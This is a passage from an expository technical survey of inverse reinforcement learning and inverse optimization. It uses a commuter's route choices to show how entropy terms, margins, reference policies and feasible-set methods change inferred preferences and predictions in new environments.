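| 1,000 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

With few observations, the linear problems leave much more uncertainty, because a corner is optimal for many directions, while each optimal decision on a curved boundary corresponds to only one. Across all 40 settings, the 95% credible regions (the sets that should contain the true direction with 95% probability) contained it in 93% to 99% of repetitions. This is good calibration, but the researchers generated each data set with the same error model that the algorithm assumed, so the results don't show how the regions perform when that model is wrong.

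With 1,000 linear observations, the algorithm for noisy decisions took 81,281 seconds (more than 22 hours) because it solves every forward problem again at each step. The algorithm for varying weights, which solves one inverse problem per observation at the start, took 653 seconds.

The model with varying weights explains data set 3 sensibly, without a trivial objective or a tie, because it allows the commuter to be in a hurry on some days and short of money on others. If the direction of the weights varies symmetrically around an average, that average lies halfway between the two edges of the wedge, because A and C have equal shares. It is about $12.91 an hour when time is measured in minutes.

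However, the algorithm replaces each observed decision with a single weight vector that would explain it, and for a day on route B, any value of time from $8 to $18 would do so. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi point out that the choice of vector matters less when the options vary. But the commuter has the same three routes every morning, so the arbitrary choice still affects the estimate however long the record is.

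## What does adding an entropy term do?

Margins, norms, fixed coefficients and reference objectives restrict which objective the analyst may report, whereas an entropy term changes the forward problem. The agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. If the reward is zero, only the most unpredictable behavior is optimal, so observed behavior can contradict a zero reward.

The *entropy* of a policy measures its unpredictability. For a single choice it is

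H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a commuter who takes the same route every day and 0.95 for the 20/60/20 split of data set 3. Its maximum is log 3 = 1.10, for a commuter who picks each of the three routes with equal probability. The agent maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) + λH(π),

where λ is the *temperature*.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot raise this total. That requires r(a) − λ log π(a) to have the same value for every option, which gives

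r(a) − r(b) = λ log( π(a) / π(b) ).

With the entropy term, the optimal policy is the softmax formula, which makes each option's probability proportional to exp(r(a)/λ). If all the rewards are equal, the agent picks each option equally often. Every option gets some probability, however low its reward. Rawat and Rust explain that designers of learning agents adopted the entropy term for this reason, since an agent that learns by trial and error has to keep trying every action.

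In a Markov decision process, the same rule holds in each state, with an action's value Q(s,a) in place of its immediate reward.

### From maximum entropy to regularized IRL

Ziebart and colleagues introduced *maximum entropy IRL* in 2008. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of its transitions. This matches the behavior of an agent who receives the entropy bonus only when transitions are deterministic. Suppose a safe action leads to a reward of 1, while a gamble leads to 2 or −2 with equal chances. At a temperature of 1, the agent with the bonus gambles 27% of the time, because the gamble is worth 0 on average. The trajectory model predicts 58%, because the exponential of 2 is much larger than the exponentials of the other rewards. Later versions, known as maximum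 *causal* entropy, use the agent with the bonus, as does the rest of this section.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the method to any bonus that is strongly concave in the policy. Each reward then has a single optimal policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain every expert. The analyst looks for the reward that minimizes

max over π of [ r·d + λH(π) ] − [ r·d̂ + λH(π̂) ],

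where d is the occupancy measure of π, d̂ and π̂ describe the expert, and H averages the entropy over the states a policy visits. This is the suboptimality loss with the bonus added on both sides.

The table gives this loss for the commuter at a temperature of 1, with weights of k × (0.2, 1). These weights all imply that the commuter's time is worth $12 an hour.

| Size k | B every day | 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 20% A, 60% B, 20% C |
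|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.06 |

Without the entropy term, shrinking the weights always reduced the loss, and zero weights fitted any data. With it, zero weights have a positive loss on all three records, because they predict that the commuter takes each route on a third of days. For data set 3, that loss is only 0.15 a day, but it accumulates, so after 100 days the record is about 2.8 million times as likely under the best weights as under zero weights.

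Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, minimizing this loss with unlimited data gives the same answer as maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions. With finite data, the two agree if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the likelihood problem can have misleading local optima, while the loss remains convex.

### What an indifferent agent does

The other trivial rewards have the same effect as the zero reward. The two-state reward (1, 10, 0, −9) still makes every policy equally rewarding, so the policies differ only in their entropy bonus, and the agent stays or goes with equal probability in both states. When every state offers the same number of actions, a trivial reward fits the expert's behavior if and only if the expert takes all the actions equally often in each state.

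When states offer different numbers of actions, the indifferent agent no longer chooses uniformly. Suppose it can go left, to a room with one exit, or right, to a room with three exits, and the episode ends after it exits. With zero reward and a temperature of 1, the right-hand room is worth log 3, the entropy the agent can collect by choosing an exit at random. Under the softmax formula, the agent therefore goes right 75% of the time. This makes the four complete paths equally likely, rather than the two doors. An analyst who saw an expert go right half the time would infer that the expert disliked the right-hand room, although the expert may have simply picked either door with equal probability.

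### The commuter's records under the softmax model

In data set 3 the commuter takes B three times as often as A and three times as often as C. At a temperature of 1, B must therefore beat each of them by log 3:

3m − 10t = 1.10 and 15t − 2m = 1.10.

These are the equations for equal margins, with 1.10 in place of 1. The solution is 1.10 × (0.2, 1), or about (0.22, 1.10), and the value of time is $12 an hour. The frequencies determine B's margin, which the analyst had to choose in the margin method. With a split of 10/80/10, B is eight times as common as each alternative, so the multiplier rises to log 8 = 2.08 and the direction of the solution stays the same.

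The softmax model also works on records where a margin fails. If the share of B falls to 45%, with A and C equally common, the augmented suboptimality loss with a margin of 1 returns zero, but the softmax fit still gives $12 an hour, with a size of 0.49. The size reaches zero only when all three routes are equally common.

Unequal shares change the estimated value of time. If the commuter takes A on 30% of days, B on 60% and C on 10%, then B has to beat A by log 2 and C by log 6, and the estimate is $14.33 an hour. If the commuter takes A and B on 49% of days each and C on the other 2%, the estimate is exactly $18, the value at which A and B tie. A margin requirement is meant to prevent such a tie, but in the softmax model two tied options should be equally common.

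Data set 1, in which the commuter takes B every day, has no best fit. B's share under the model approaches 100% as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the loss keeps falling and the estimate diverges. The direction of the weights remains as uncertain as in the original wedge, because any value of time strictly between $8 and $18 can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The endpoints no longer fit, because B ties with another route there and the commuter would take B on at most half of days. A solver will stop at some large weights that depend on its settings. A prior or a penalty on the size of the weights gives a finite answer, as with Ramachandran and Amir's method, but then determines that size.

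Data set 2, with A on one day and C on the other, gives (0, 0) if the weights cannot be negative. A commuter who chose at random would have a quicker and cheaper trip on average than this record shows, so increasing either weight from zero raises the loss at first. Because the loss is convex, no non-negative weights do better than zero. The answer (0, 0) now means that the commuter chooses at random, which implies that B would turn up on a third of days in a longer record. The analyst can check this. If negative weights are allowed, the estimate again diverges, this time in the direction (−1, −5), which describes a commuter who likes delay and expense.

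Under the softmax model, a longer record makes the estimate more precise, whereas further days on route B left the consistent set unchanged. With the split of data set 3, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about $10.65 to $13.35 after 100 days and $11.57 to $12.43 after 1,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Their result holds even if the expert doesn't follow the softmax rule, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best within the model, which may differ from the expert's true preferences.

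### What stays free

A perfect record of the policy still leaves many rewards. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s), and Q(s,a) is also the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward has to be

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where v is the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can play this role. For every choice of v there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. The last two terms are potential shaping.

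With an entropy term, as without one, every reward that fits the expert's policy is a trivial reward minus a penalty. The penalty is now −λ log π(a|s), so the expert's action frequencies determine it completely. Even if the expert takes every action, rarer actions now carry larger penalties.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). It fits any expert who takes every action, whatever the environment, because it only restates the observed policy. For data set 3, it gives routes A, B and C rewards of −1.61, −0.51 and −1.61, the logarithms of their frequencies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This reward isn't trivial, since it ranks the routes and makes an exact prediction. But the analyst could have written it down from the frequencies alone, without considering minutes, dollars or what any action leads to.

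Jeon and colleagues show that an agent maximizing the reward λ log π(a|s) plus the entropy bonus is minimizing a measure of distance between its own policy and the expert's. They present this reward as practical because computing it requires only the bonus and its gradient, whereas an earlier solution to regularized IRL required knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Leaving out the environment makes the reward easy to compute, but also uninformative about goals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards *myopic* and prove that searching among them is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, which is ordinary imitation.

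The two-state example shows what the myopic reward leaves out. Suppose the expert moves to state 2 on 90% of its visits to state 1, and stays in state 2 on 90% of its visits there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, both of these rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly.

| Action | Myopic reward | Reward for being in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −2.30 | 0 |
| State 1, go | −0.11 | 0 |
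| State 2, stay | −0.11 | 2.44 |
| State 2, go | −2.30 | 2.44 |

The second reward is for being in state 2, while the first is for choosing "go" in state 1 and "stay" in state 2, wherever those actions lead. If the effects of the two actions were swapped, so that "stay" moved the agent and "go" did not, an agent optimizing the second reward would swap its actions too. An agent optimizing the first would keep choosing the same actions and would usually leave state 2.

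Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly assume a myopic expert. They show that *guided cost learning*, a method that fits rewards to whole trajectories, generally finds a reward whose value function is the same in every state once the method is adapted to random transitions and time-varying rewards. That reward reproduces the expert's policy but is not guaranteed to carry over to an agent facing different transitions.

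To separate immediate rewards from the value of what follows, an analyst needs to see behaviour under a second set of conditions. In the two-state example, an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would choose the action that leads to state 2 77% of the time if the reward is for being in state 2, and still 90% of the time if the reward is myopic. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or transitions, determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. They tested this numerically with random rewards for 10 states and 5 actions, giving the algorithm the exact optimal policies. With one policy, at a discount factor of 0.95, the learned rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were far from the true ones. Adding the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 cut the errors about tenfold.

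These results concern finite sets of states and actions. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the description of which parts of the reward remain undetermined to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, over a fixed number of steps. The reward can again change by potential shaping, and it can also change on state-action pairs that have zero probability. These pairs are the same for every reward, because an agent with an entropy bonus spreads its choices over all the actions.

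They also give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A change in the weights goes undetected exactly when the loss is flat in that direction. The flat directions are the same at every set of weights, so the analyst can check for them before fitting anything. For the commuter, the loss is flat in a direction if the corresponding combination of minutes and dollars is the same for all three routes. No such combination exists with route B at $3. With B at $4, minutes + 5 × dollars is 50 for every route, so the entropy term cannot single out one set of weights. If the commuter kept to a 20/60/20 split at that price, every value of time above $12 an hour would fit equally well. None would fit closely, because the best weights put B at only 34% of days.

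### What the temperature measures

The data determine only the ratio of the reward to the temperature λ. The weights estimated from data set 3 are (0.22, 1.10) at λ = 1 and (2.2, 11) at λ = 10. As λ approaches zero, they shrink towards (0, 0), which is the only exact fit without an entropy term. Like a norm constraint, choosing the temperature fixes the scale of the weights but does not change the value of time.

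An analyst who prefers dollars can set m to 1 and estimate λ instead. This gives a temperature of $0.91 for data set 3 and $0.48 for the 10/80/10 split. The temperature describes how large a cost difference must be before the commuter reliably responds to it.

Kang proves that the hidden random payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models lead to the same softmax formula if they are independent across the options and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, which has a bell-like curve. A temperature of 1 corresponds to the standard Gumbel distribution. No record of states and actions can show whether an agent has these hidden payoffs or an entropy bonus. In data set 3, the hidden payoffs would have a standard deviation of about $1.17.

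With hidden payoffs, route A was the right choice on the mornings when the commuter took it. With an entropy bonus, the commuter values variety enough to sometimes take a worse route. A third reading is that the commuter makes mistakes, more often when the routes are nearly equally good. Under all three, the analyst infers weak preferences from inconsistent behaviour, so a commuter who cares a great deal about time and money but is easily distracted would get the same small weights as one who hardly cares.

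The hidden payoffs must also be independent across routes, which is a strong assumption. Being late for a meeting gives a commuter the same reason to prefer A to B and B to C. Independent payoffs exclude this kind of shared influence, which the Bayesian model with weights that vary from day to day allows.

### The choice of default

With the *Shannon entropy* bonus H(π), an indifferent commuter chooses uniformly. The analyst can set a different default by replacing the bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is the *relative entropy*, λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and the best policy becomes proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ). When the reward is zero, the best policy is π₀.

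If the reference is last year's record, and that was also 20/60/20, data set 3 gives zero weights. With a uniform reference, the same data give $12 an hour. Both answers are correct, but the zero weights mean only that the commuter's behaviour hasn't changed, not that the commuter is indifferent to time and money. The reference has the same role as the reference objective in the nearest-objective method, except that the analyst states it as behaviour.

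A uniform default over the routes seems neutral because they come as a list, but no default seems neutral for continuous choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define entropy relative to a *reference measure*, which sets how much weight each range of actions gets before rewards are considered. For example, a driver might cover 20 kilometres at a steady speed between 20 and 60 kilometres an hour. If the analyst records the speed and gives all speeds equal weight, an indifferent driver exceeds 40 kilometres an hour on half of the trips. If the analyst records the duration, which runs from 20 to 60 minutes, and gives all durations equal weight, the same driver exceeds 40 kilometres an hour on a quarter of the trips. A real driver who exceeds it on 40% of trips therefore appears to dislike speed in the first case and to like it in the second.

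The form of the bonus can also change the estimate. Jeon and colleagues study *Tsallis entropy* as an alternative. In its simplest version the bonus is ½(1 − Σ π(a)²), and at a temperature of 1 the difference in reward between two options the agent uses equals the difference between their probabilities, instead of the logarithm of their ratio. An indifferent agent still chooses uniformly. For data set 3, B's reward must exceed that of the other routes by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the weights are (0.08, 0.4) and the value of time is again $12 an hour. For the 30/60/10 split, Tsallis entropy gives $13.26 an hour instead of $14.33.

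Tsallis entropy can also fit the commuter who takes B every day, because it lets an agent give an option zero probability. The commuter always takes B if it beats each alternative by at least 1. Any weights that achieve this fit exactly, and the smallest are (0.2, 1). The margin method with equal margins requires the same lead, so for a perfectly consistent commuter, its margin of 1 is equivalent to a Tsallis bonus with a temperature of 1.

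### Listing a route twice

Suppose route A is a bus service that two companies run, with the same duration and fare, and the analyst lists it as two routes. The commuter doesn't care which company's bus arrives first, so A's 20% of days becomes 10% for each. B is now six times as common as either version of A, and the equations are

3m − 10t = log 6 = 1.79 and 15t − 2m = log 3 = 1.10.

The solution is about (0.28, 1.51), or $10.90 an hour. The commuter's behaviour is the same as before, but adding a line to the table has lowered the estimated value of time by $1.10. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

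The effect comes from the hidden payoffs. Each listed route gets an independent payoff, so two versions of A give the commuter two chances of a good draw. By Kang's formula for the best of several such draws, two equal options are equivalent to a single option that is better by log 2, or 0.69. Since the commuter still takes A only 20% of the time despite this advantage, the analyst concludes that A must be worse than it looked. In the entropy account, the commuter gets a bonus just for splitting trips between the two companies.

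| Route listed twice | Weights (t, m) | Value of time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.22, 1.10) | $12.00 |
| A | (0.28, 1.51) | $10.90 |
| B | (0.08, 0.41) | $12.00 |
| C | (0.30, 1.38) | $13.21 |

Listing A a hundred times gives $9.14, and the estimate approaches $8 as more copies are added. Duplicates also distort predictions. If the analyst uses the weights for three routes and a second company starts running route A, the model predicts that A's total share will jump from 20% to 33%, with most of the gain coming from B.

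The analyst can fix an exact duplicate by merging the two entries, or by giving each half the weight of B and C in the reference policy. Near-duplicates are harder to fix. Route D is a copy of B that takes a minute longer, so someone who knows both routes has little reason to take D. But under the weights from data set 3, D is only 0.22 worse than B, and the model predicts that the commuter will take D on 32% of days.

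The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Many routes in a road network share most of their streets, so anyone fitting a softmax model to such data has to decide when two overlapping routes count as one, and more trips do not remove that need. After 1,000 days of data set 3, the commuter's interval with three listed routes is $11.57 to $12.43, which excludes the $10.90 estimated from the same days with four listed routes.

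## Does the choice of fix change what the objective predicts?

Suppose the commuter moves house and now chooses between an express train, which takes 10 minutes and costs $10, and a local train, which takes 40 minutes and costs $3. The express saves 30 minutes for $7, so it is better for anyone who values time at more than $14 an hour. The table applies the objectives inferred from the three old records to this choice.

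| Record | Fix | Value of time per hour | Assumption behind the figure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B every day | Margin of 1 against each route | $12 | A and C are equally bad | Local |
| 1 | Margin equal to the difference in minutes | $13 | Slower or faster routes need bigger margins, dearer ones do not | Local |
| 1 | Incenter | $12.91 or $11.09 | Time in minutes or in hours | Local |
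| 1 | Largest gap over random choice, weights sum to 1 | $18 or $8 | Time in minutes or in hours | Express or local |
| 1 | Weights sum to 1, or one weight fixed | Anything from $8 to $18 | Where the solver stops | Either |
| 1 | Nearest to a reference of $30 | $18 | The reference | Express |
| 1 | Softmax | Anything between $8 and $18 | Where the solver stops | Either |
| 2: A once, C once | Margin of 1 | None (zero weights) | Any mistake counts the same | None |
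| 2 | Dollar weight fixed at 1 | $8 | Mistakes count in dollars | Local |
| 2 | Minute weight fixed at 1 | $18 | Mistakes count in minutes | Express |
| 2 | Absolute weights sum to 1, either sign | $12, with both weights negative | People may like delay and expense | Express |
| 2 | Softmax, non-negative weights | None (zero weights) | Indifferent people choose at random | Each on half of days |
| 3: 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | Margin of 1 | $12 | Days on A and C are mistakes | Local |
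| 3 | Weights sum to 1 | $8 or $18 | Time in minutes or in hours | Local or express |
| 3 | Nearest to any reference, exact fit | None (zero weights) | Every day's choice was optimal | None |
| 3 | Softmax | $12 | Three separate routes | Local on 75% of days |

Every figure from $8 to $18 ranks route B first among the old routes, alone or in a tie, so we can't tell which figure is right by observing a commuter who always takes B. In the new choice, however, the predicted route changes at $14. Most of the margin methods make the same prediction because they aim for the middle of the range, which is below $14. The methods that end on the edge of the range can land on either side of $14, depending on the unit of time or the analyst's initial guess.

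Four rows give $12 an hour, but only three of them predict that the commuter takes the local train. In the fourth, the commuter likes delay and expense and takes the express, because spending an extra $7 gives more pleasure than 30 more minutes of travel would. Publishing only the ratio of the weights would hide this difference.

The softmax model predicts a frequency, which depends on how the analyst lists the routes. With three routes listed, the local train's lead is 1.10, the same as B's lead over A and C, so the model predicts that the commuter takes it on 75% of days. Listing route A twice raises the prediction to 91%, and listing route C twice lowers it to 63%.

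The fixes can lead to different predictions even without new routes. Suppose the commute stays the same but route B closes. Route A now saves 25 minutes over C for $5, so the commuter prefers A only if they value an hour at more than $12. An analyst who required equal margins predicts indifference, one who measured the margin in minutes predicts A, and one who measured it in dollars predicts C. All three worked from a record in which the commuter never took A or C. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that optimal behaviour reveals which policies are best but not how the others rank, except in a process with one state and two actions.

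### When an arbitrary choice does no harm

Multiplying an objective by a positive number never changes which option it predicts is best. Adding a term that is trivial in the old setting doesn't change predictions there, but it can change them in a new setting where the term is not trivial.

Both outcomes occur in the version of the commuter's problem where B costs $4. At that price, minutes + 5 × dollars equals 50 for every route. The weights (1 + k, 5k) add k times this trivial objective to a pure preference for speed. For every k, route A beats B by 10 and C by 25, so all of these weights are consistent with a commuter who always takes A. No record of choices among these routes can determine k, even with a softmax model.

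On the new trains, the objective to be minimized is 10 + 60k for the express and 40 + 55k for the local. It predicts that the commuter takes the express if k is below 6 and the local if k is above 6. The analysts who picked k = 2 and k = 10 therefore disagree about every morning in the new record, although they agree about every morning in the old one. If the new choice had been between 10 minutes for $8 and 35 minutes for $3, the term would have added 50k to both, and k would not have changed the prediction.

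So a choice is harmless if it only rescales the objective or adds a term that is also trivial in the new setting, but harmful if the term is trivial only in the old setting. An analyst can test this before making predictions by checking whether the term has the same total for every new option.

This rule does not cover all the ambiguity in models that assume exact optimization. The weights (1, 5) and (3, 10) both explain a commuter who always takes B at $3, but they differ by more than scale and a trivial term. They imply different answers about how much worse A and C are than B, which matters once the new setting removes B or adds another option.

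Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model that only reproduces past behaviour will mislead a government that uses it to choose a policy. Predicting behaviour under new conditions requires the particular rewards that people face, not just a reward that fits their past behaviour. In the example of the firm with the unlisted building, the wrong scrap value still gave the right answer about a grant but failed for a flood.

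### Rewards that match in one environment only

Skalse and Abate ask how bad the mismatch can be in a Markov decision process. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing scale and every trivial term. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and the maximum distance, 1, means they rank the policies in opposite order.

If the agent really follows the assumed softmax model, all the rewards that fit its behavior are at distance 0 from one another in the environment where the analyst collected the data. The choice of fix therefore does not change the predictions in that environment.

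Moving to another environment reverses this. Suppose the reward depends on the state, action and next state. If the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, the rewards that fit any observed behaviour include pairs whose distance from each other is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for optimal agents and for the usual models of noisy agents.

A small change in the environment can greatly change what a reward predicts. Suppose a train line cancels 1% of its trains, and an analyst adds to the commuter's reward a bonus of 1 whenever the train runs and a penalty of 99 whenever it does not. The average addition is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so it doesn't affect the commuter's choices. If cancellations rise to 2%, the addition averages 0.98 − 1.98 = −1 per trip. If the bonus and penalty are both multiplied by a hundred, the average is still 0 at 1% cancellations but −100 at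 2%, which would outweigh any real preference for the train.

Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that slips on a grid. When it steps right, it lands directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function might give 3 only for landing directly to the right. Another might give −3 for that and 3 for each of the two diagonal squares. Both average 1 for a step to the right, so the slipping agent's behavior cannot reveal which one it has. Without slipping, an agent with the first reward function goes right, and an agent with the second goes left if leftward moves have the opposite rewards.

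Changing the discount factor causes the same trouble through potential shaping. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a middle state. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it makes no difference to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same adjustment makes the detour worse by 5. They prove that the possible error again reaches the maximum for any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

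The results also apply to an analyst who has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor, even if they make no predictions for a new environment, because a misestimated environment is mathematically different from the true one.

How serious this problem is depends on which rewards the analyst is willing to consider. The train example needs a penalty of 99 on a rare event, and a smaller change in the cancellation rate would need a larger penalty to cause the same error. An analyst who believes that no single event matters that much can limit the size of rewards, which also limits the error. That limit would be a substantive claim about the agent, unlike the size limits in earlier sections, which were a convenience and excluded only the zero reward.

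However, fixing the reward's size does not protect against small errors in the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate take a reward so weak that it barely affects behaviour, and the same reward with its sign reversed. Adding the same large trivial reward to both brings them to the required size. The two agents then behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences.

Restricting the reward to states and actions excludes the train trick, because the reward then cannot depend on whether the train ran. It also makes potential shaping less safe when transition probabilities change. A shaping term that depends on the state the agent actually reaches is trivial under any transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate show that such terms and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all possible distributions over trajectories. A reward for each state and action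 has to use the term's average over next states instead. That average is computed from the old probabilities, so the term may not be trivial under new ones.

The two-state reward (1, 10, 0, −9) came from such a term. If the agent receives 10 only when it reaches state 2, and 1 when it stays in state 1, a "go" that works half the time earns 5.5 on average. The reward is then still trivial. If the agent instead receives 10 for each attempt, as in the earlier example, the reward is no longer trivial. The two versions give the same rewards in the environment where "go" always works.

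### Reporting every consistent objective

An analyst can decline to choose and report the whole consistent set. The prediction is then whatever all its members agree on.

For data set 1, the report would be "between $8 and $18 an hour". This range doesn't determine whether the commuter would take the express at $10, but it does predict that they would refuse it at $13, where the saved half hour costs $10, and accept it at $6, where the half hour costs $3. Such predictions are easy to check when the objective is linear, because a comparison between two options holds for the whole cone if it holds on the cone's edges, which for the commuter are $8 and $18 an hour.

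*Pooled inverse optimization*, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, does this for an agent who makes the same noisy decision many times. It fits one optimal decision to all the observations and reports every cost vector that makes that decision optimal. Reporting the whole set makes sense because a single vector can be far from the true one. In simulations with 10 to 50 variables, the cost vector their solver happened to return was typically 77 to 86 degrees from the true one, nearly a right angle, and raising the number of observations from 10 to 10,000 did not help.

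The quality of the reported set depends on finding the right corner of the feasible region. The fitted decision usually lands on a face next to the true corner, and the set for that face leaves out every cost under which the corner is strictly best, normally including the true cost. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a second stage that moves the fitted decision to a nearby corner, and accept the move only if the squared error rises by less than a fixed allowance.

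They tested this on random linear problems, 20 for each combination of problem size and number of observations. With 10 variables, the second stage found the true corner, and so the complete set, in 75% of problems with 10 observations, 85% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. With 50 variables, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the number of observations. In a separate test with 1,000 observations, it succeeded in all five problems with 10 variables and in none with 500 or more.

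The method assumes that the errors average out to zero around one best decision. In data set 3, the errors from the commuter's days on A and C do not, and the average trip stays one minute and 20 cents away from B however many days are recorded. With time in minutes, moving the fitted point to B adds about 0.93 to the squared error for each recorded day, while the allowance grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. After 100 days the increase is 93 and the allowance 307, so the method settles on B and reports the correct range of $8 to $18 an hour. After 1,000 days the increase is 931 and the allowance 460, so the method rejects B, stays on the side between B and C, and wrongly narrows the range to $8 an hour alone.

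In IRL the set-valued answer is the feasible reward set. An analyst can report this set by giving its formula, a trivial reward minus penalties. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take the formula from a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues.

The feasible set can be too large to predict behaviour in a new environment. For example, an expert might go from state 1 to state 2 and stay there, with a discount factor of 0.9. One reward in the set gives 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. Another gives −1 for staying in state 1, −18 for going to state 2, 2 for staying in state 2 and 19 for going back. Both make the expert's behaviour uniquely optimal. If "go" from state 1 fails half the time in the new environment, an agent with the first reward keeps trying. Under the second reward, trying until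 it works has a value of −16.4 and staying in state 1 forever has a value of −10, so the agent stays. The set therefore does not predict what the agent will do in state 1.

### Acting on the average or the worst case

A learner that has to act must also decide how to use the set of feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that must behave as the expert would want in a new environment, and they sort existing methods by how each treats the feasible rewards. A best-case method plans with any one of them, with no guarantee that it is the true one. A worst-case method chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall over the feasible rewards is smallest. An average-case method minimizes the average shortfall, weighted by a prior over those rewards.

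Both of the cautious approaches need the analyst to bound the set first. Without a bound, the worst case is infinite, since multiplying a reward multiplies the shortfall. For the commuter, setting the bound amounts to choosing a unit for regret. In dollars, the worst-case regret is $2 for the local train, which occurs if time is worth $18 an hour, and $3 for the express, which occurs if it is worth $8. In minutes, the figures are 6.7 and 22.5, so the local train has the smaller worst case in both units. When route B closes, the recommendation depends on the unit. In dollars, A is better, with a worst case of $1.67 against $2.50 for C, but in minutes C is better, with 8.3 against 12.5.

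In the average-case approach, the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the optimal policy for the average reward, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this average reward the *centroid* and look for a prior that makes it fair.

The usual prior, which gives equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1, favors some expert behaviors over others before any data arrive. In the two-state process with a discount factor of 0.9, an expert with a reward drawn from that prior stays wherever it starts only about 3% of the time. It has a 34% chance of settling in state 1, the same chance of settling in state 2, and a 29% chance of moving back and forth forever. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such bias exists in general and replace the prior with one that is uniform over rewards with bounded values and bounded penalties. Their prior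 makes every deterministic policy equally likely.

With this prior they can calculate the centroid by hand:

- **Optimal expert:** 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits, 0 for every other action there, and the same intermediate value for all actions in states it never visits.
- **Expert with an entropy bonus:** the logarithm of the probability of each action.
- **Expert who chooses by a softmax over the ordinary optimal values:** the logarithm of the action's probability divided by the probability of the most common action.

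This happens because the prior treats positive and negative state values alike, so the trivial part averages to zero. Only the average penalty remains, and it is the same for every action an optimal expert avoids. The second formula is the myopic reward of the previous section, so averaging over everything the analyst does not know about the expert's goals removes those goals from the reward.

Estimating the centroid takes little data when the expert is optimal. If the expert visits 10 states and reaches the rarest of them in a tenth of its trajectories, 53 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence, provided each is at least as long as the number of states in the environment. The guarantee requires far more data for an expert with an entropy bonus, because the analyst has to estimate small probabilities and take their logarithms. With 10 states, two actions,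 no action rarer than 10% and a permitted error of 0.1, the sufficient number is nearly nine million, though this worst-case bound may greatly overstate what is necessary.

Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. The optimal expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, each move took the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs parts of the grid were off limits. Planning with the centroid produced a policy similar to one that copies the expert's visits and actions as closely as the new environment allows, and results were similar for the noisy experts. The experiment compared the centroid with imitation, not with a known true reward, so it doesn't show whether the expert would have wanted its actions replayed.

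The choice of fix does not always change the prediction in the two-state process. For the expert who goes to state 2 and stays, the centroid has the same weakness as the myopic reward. If the two actions swap their effects, an agent in state 1 can choose "go" forever, collecting 1 at every step without reaching state 2. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that their prior may be unbiased only in the original environment, and that earlier researchers had found the log-probability reward unreliable in new environments. They defend it as the best response when the analyst has no other information. But an analyst who suspects that the expert was trying to reach a particular state has information that the centroid ignores.

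Inverse optimization can also act on a set. *Conformal inverse optimization*, a 2024 method, builds a set of plausible parameters and uses robust optimization to find the decision with the best worst case over that set. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi note that the method does not model how the data arose. Conformal methods in general adjust the size of a set until it accounts for a chosen share of held-out observations, and they rely on future observations resembling those.

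Applying this idea by hand to data set 3 shows how the chosen share of days affects the result. Values of time of $18 or more explain the days on A, values from $8 to $18 explain the days on B, and values of $8 or less explain the days on C. A set that accounts for 60% of days could contain $12 alone, while one that accounts for every day must reach from $8 to $18. A set that accounts for 80% can run from $12 up to $18 or from $12 down to $8. With regret in dollars, the robust choice is the express if the set runs up to $18 (a worst case of $1 against $2) and the local if it runs down to $8. Growing the set evenly around a central estimate would avoid that ambiguity, but that estimate has to come from one of the fixes.

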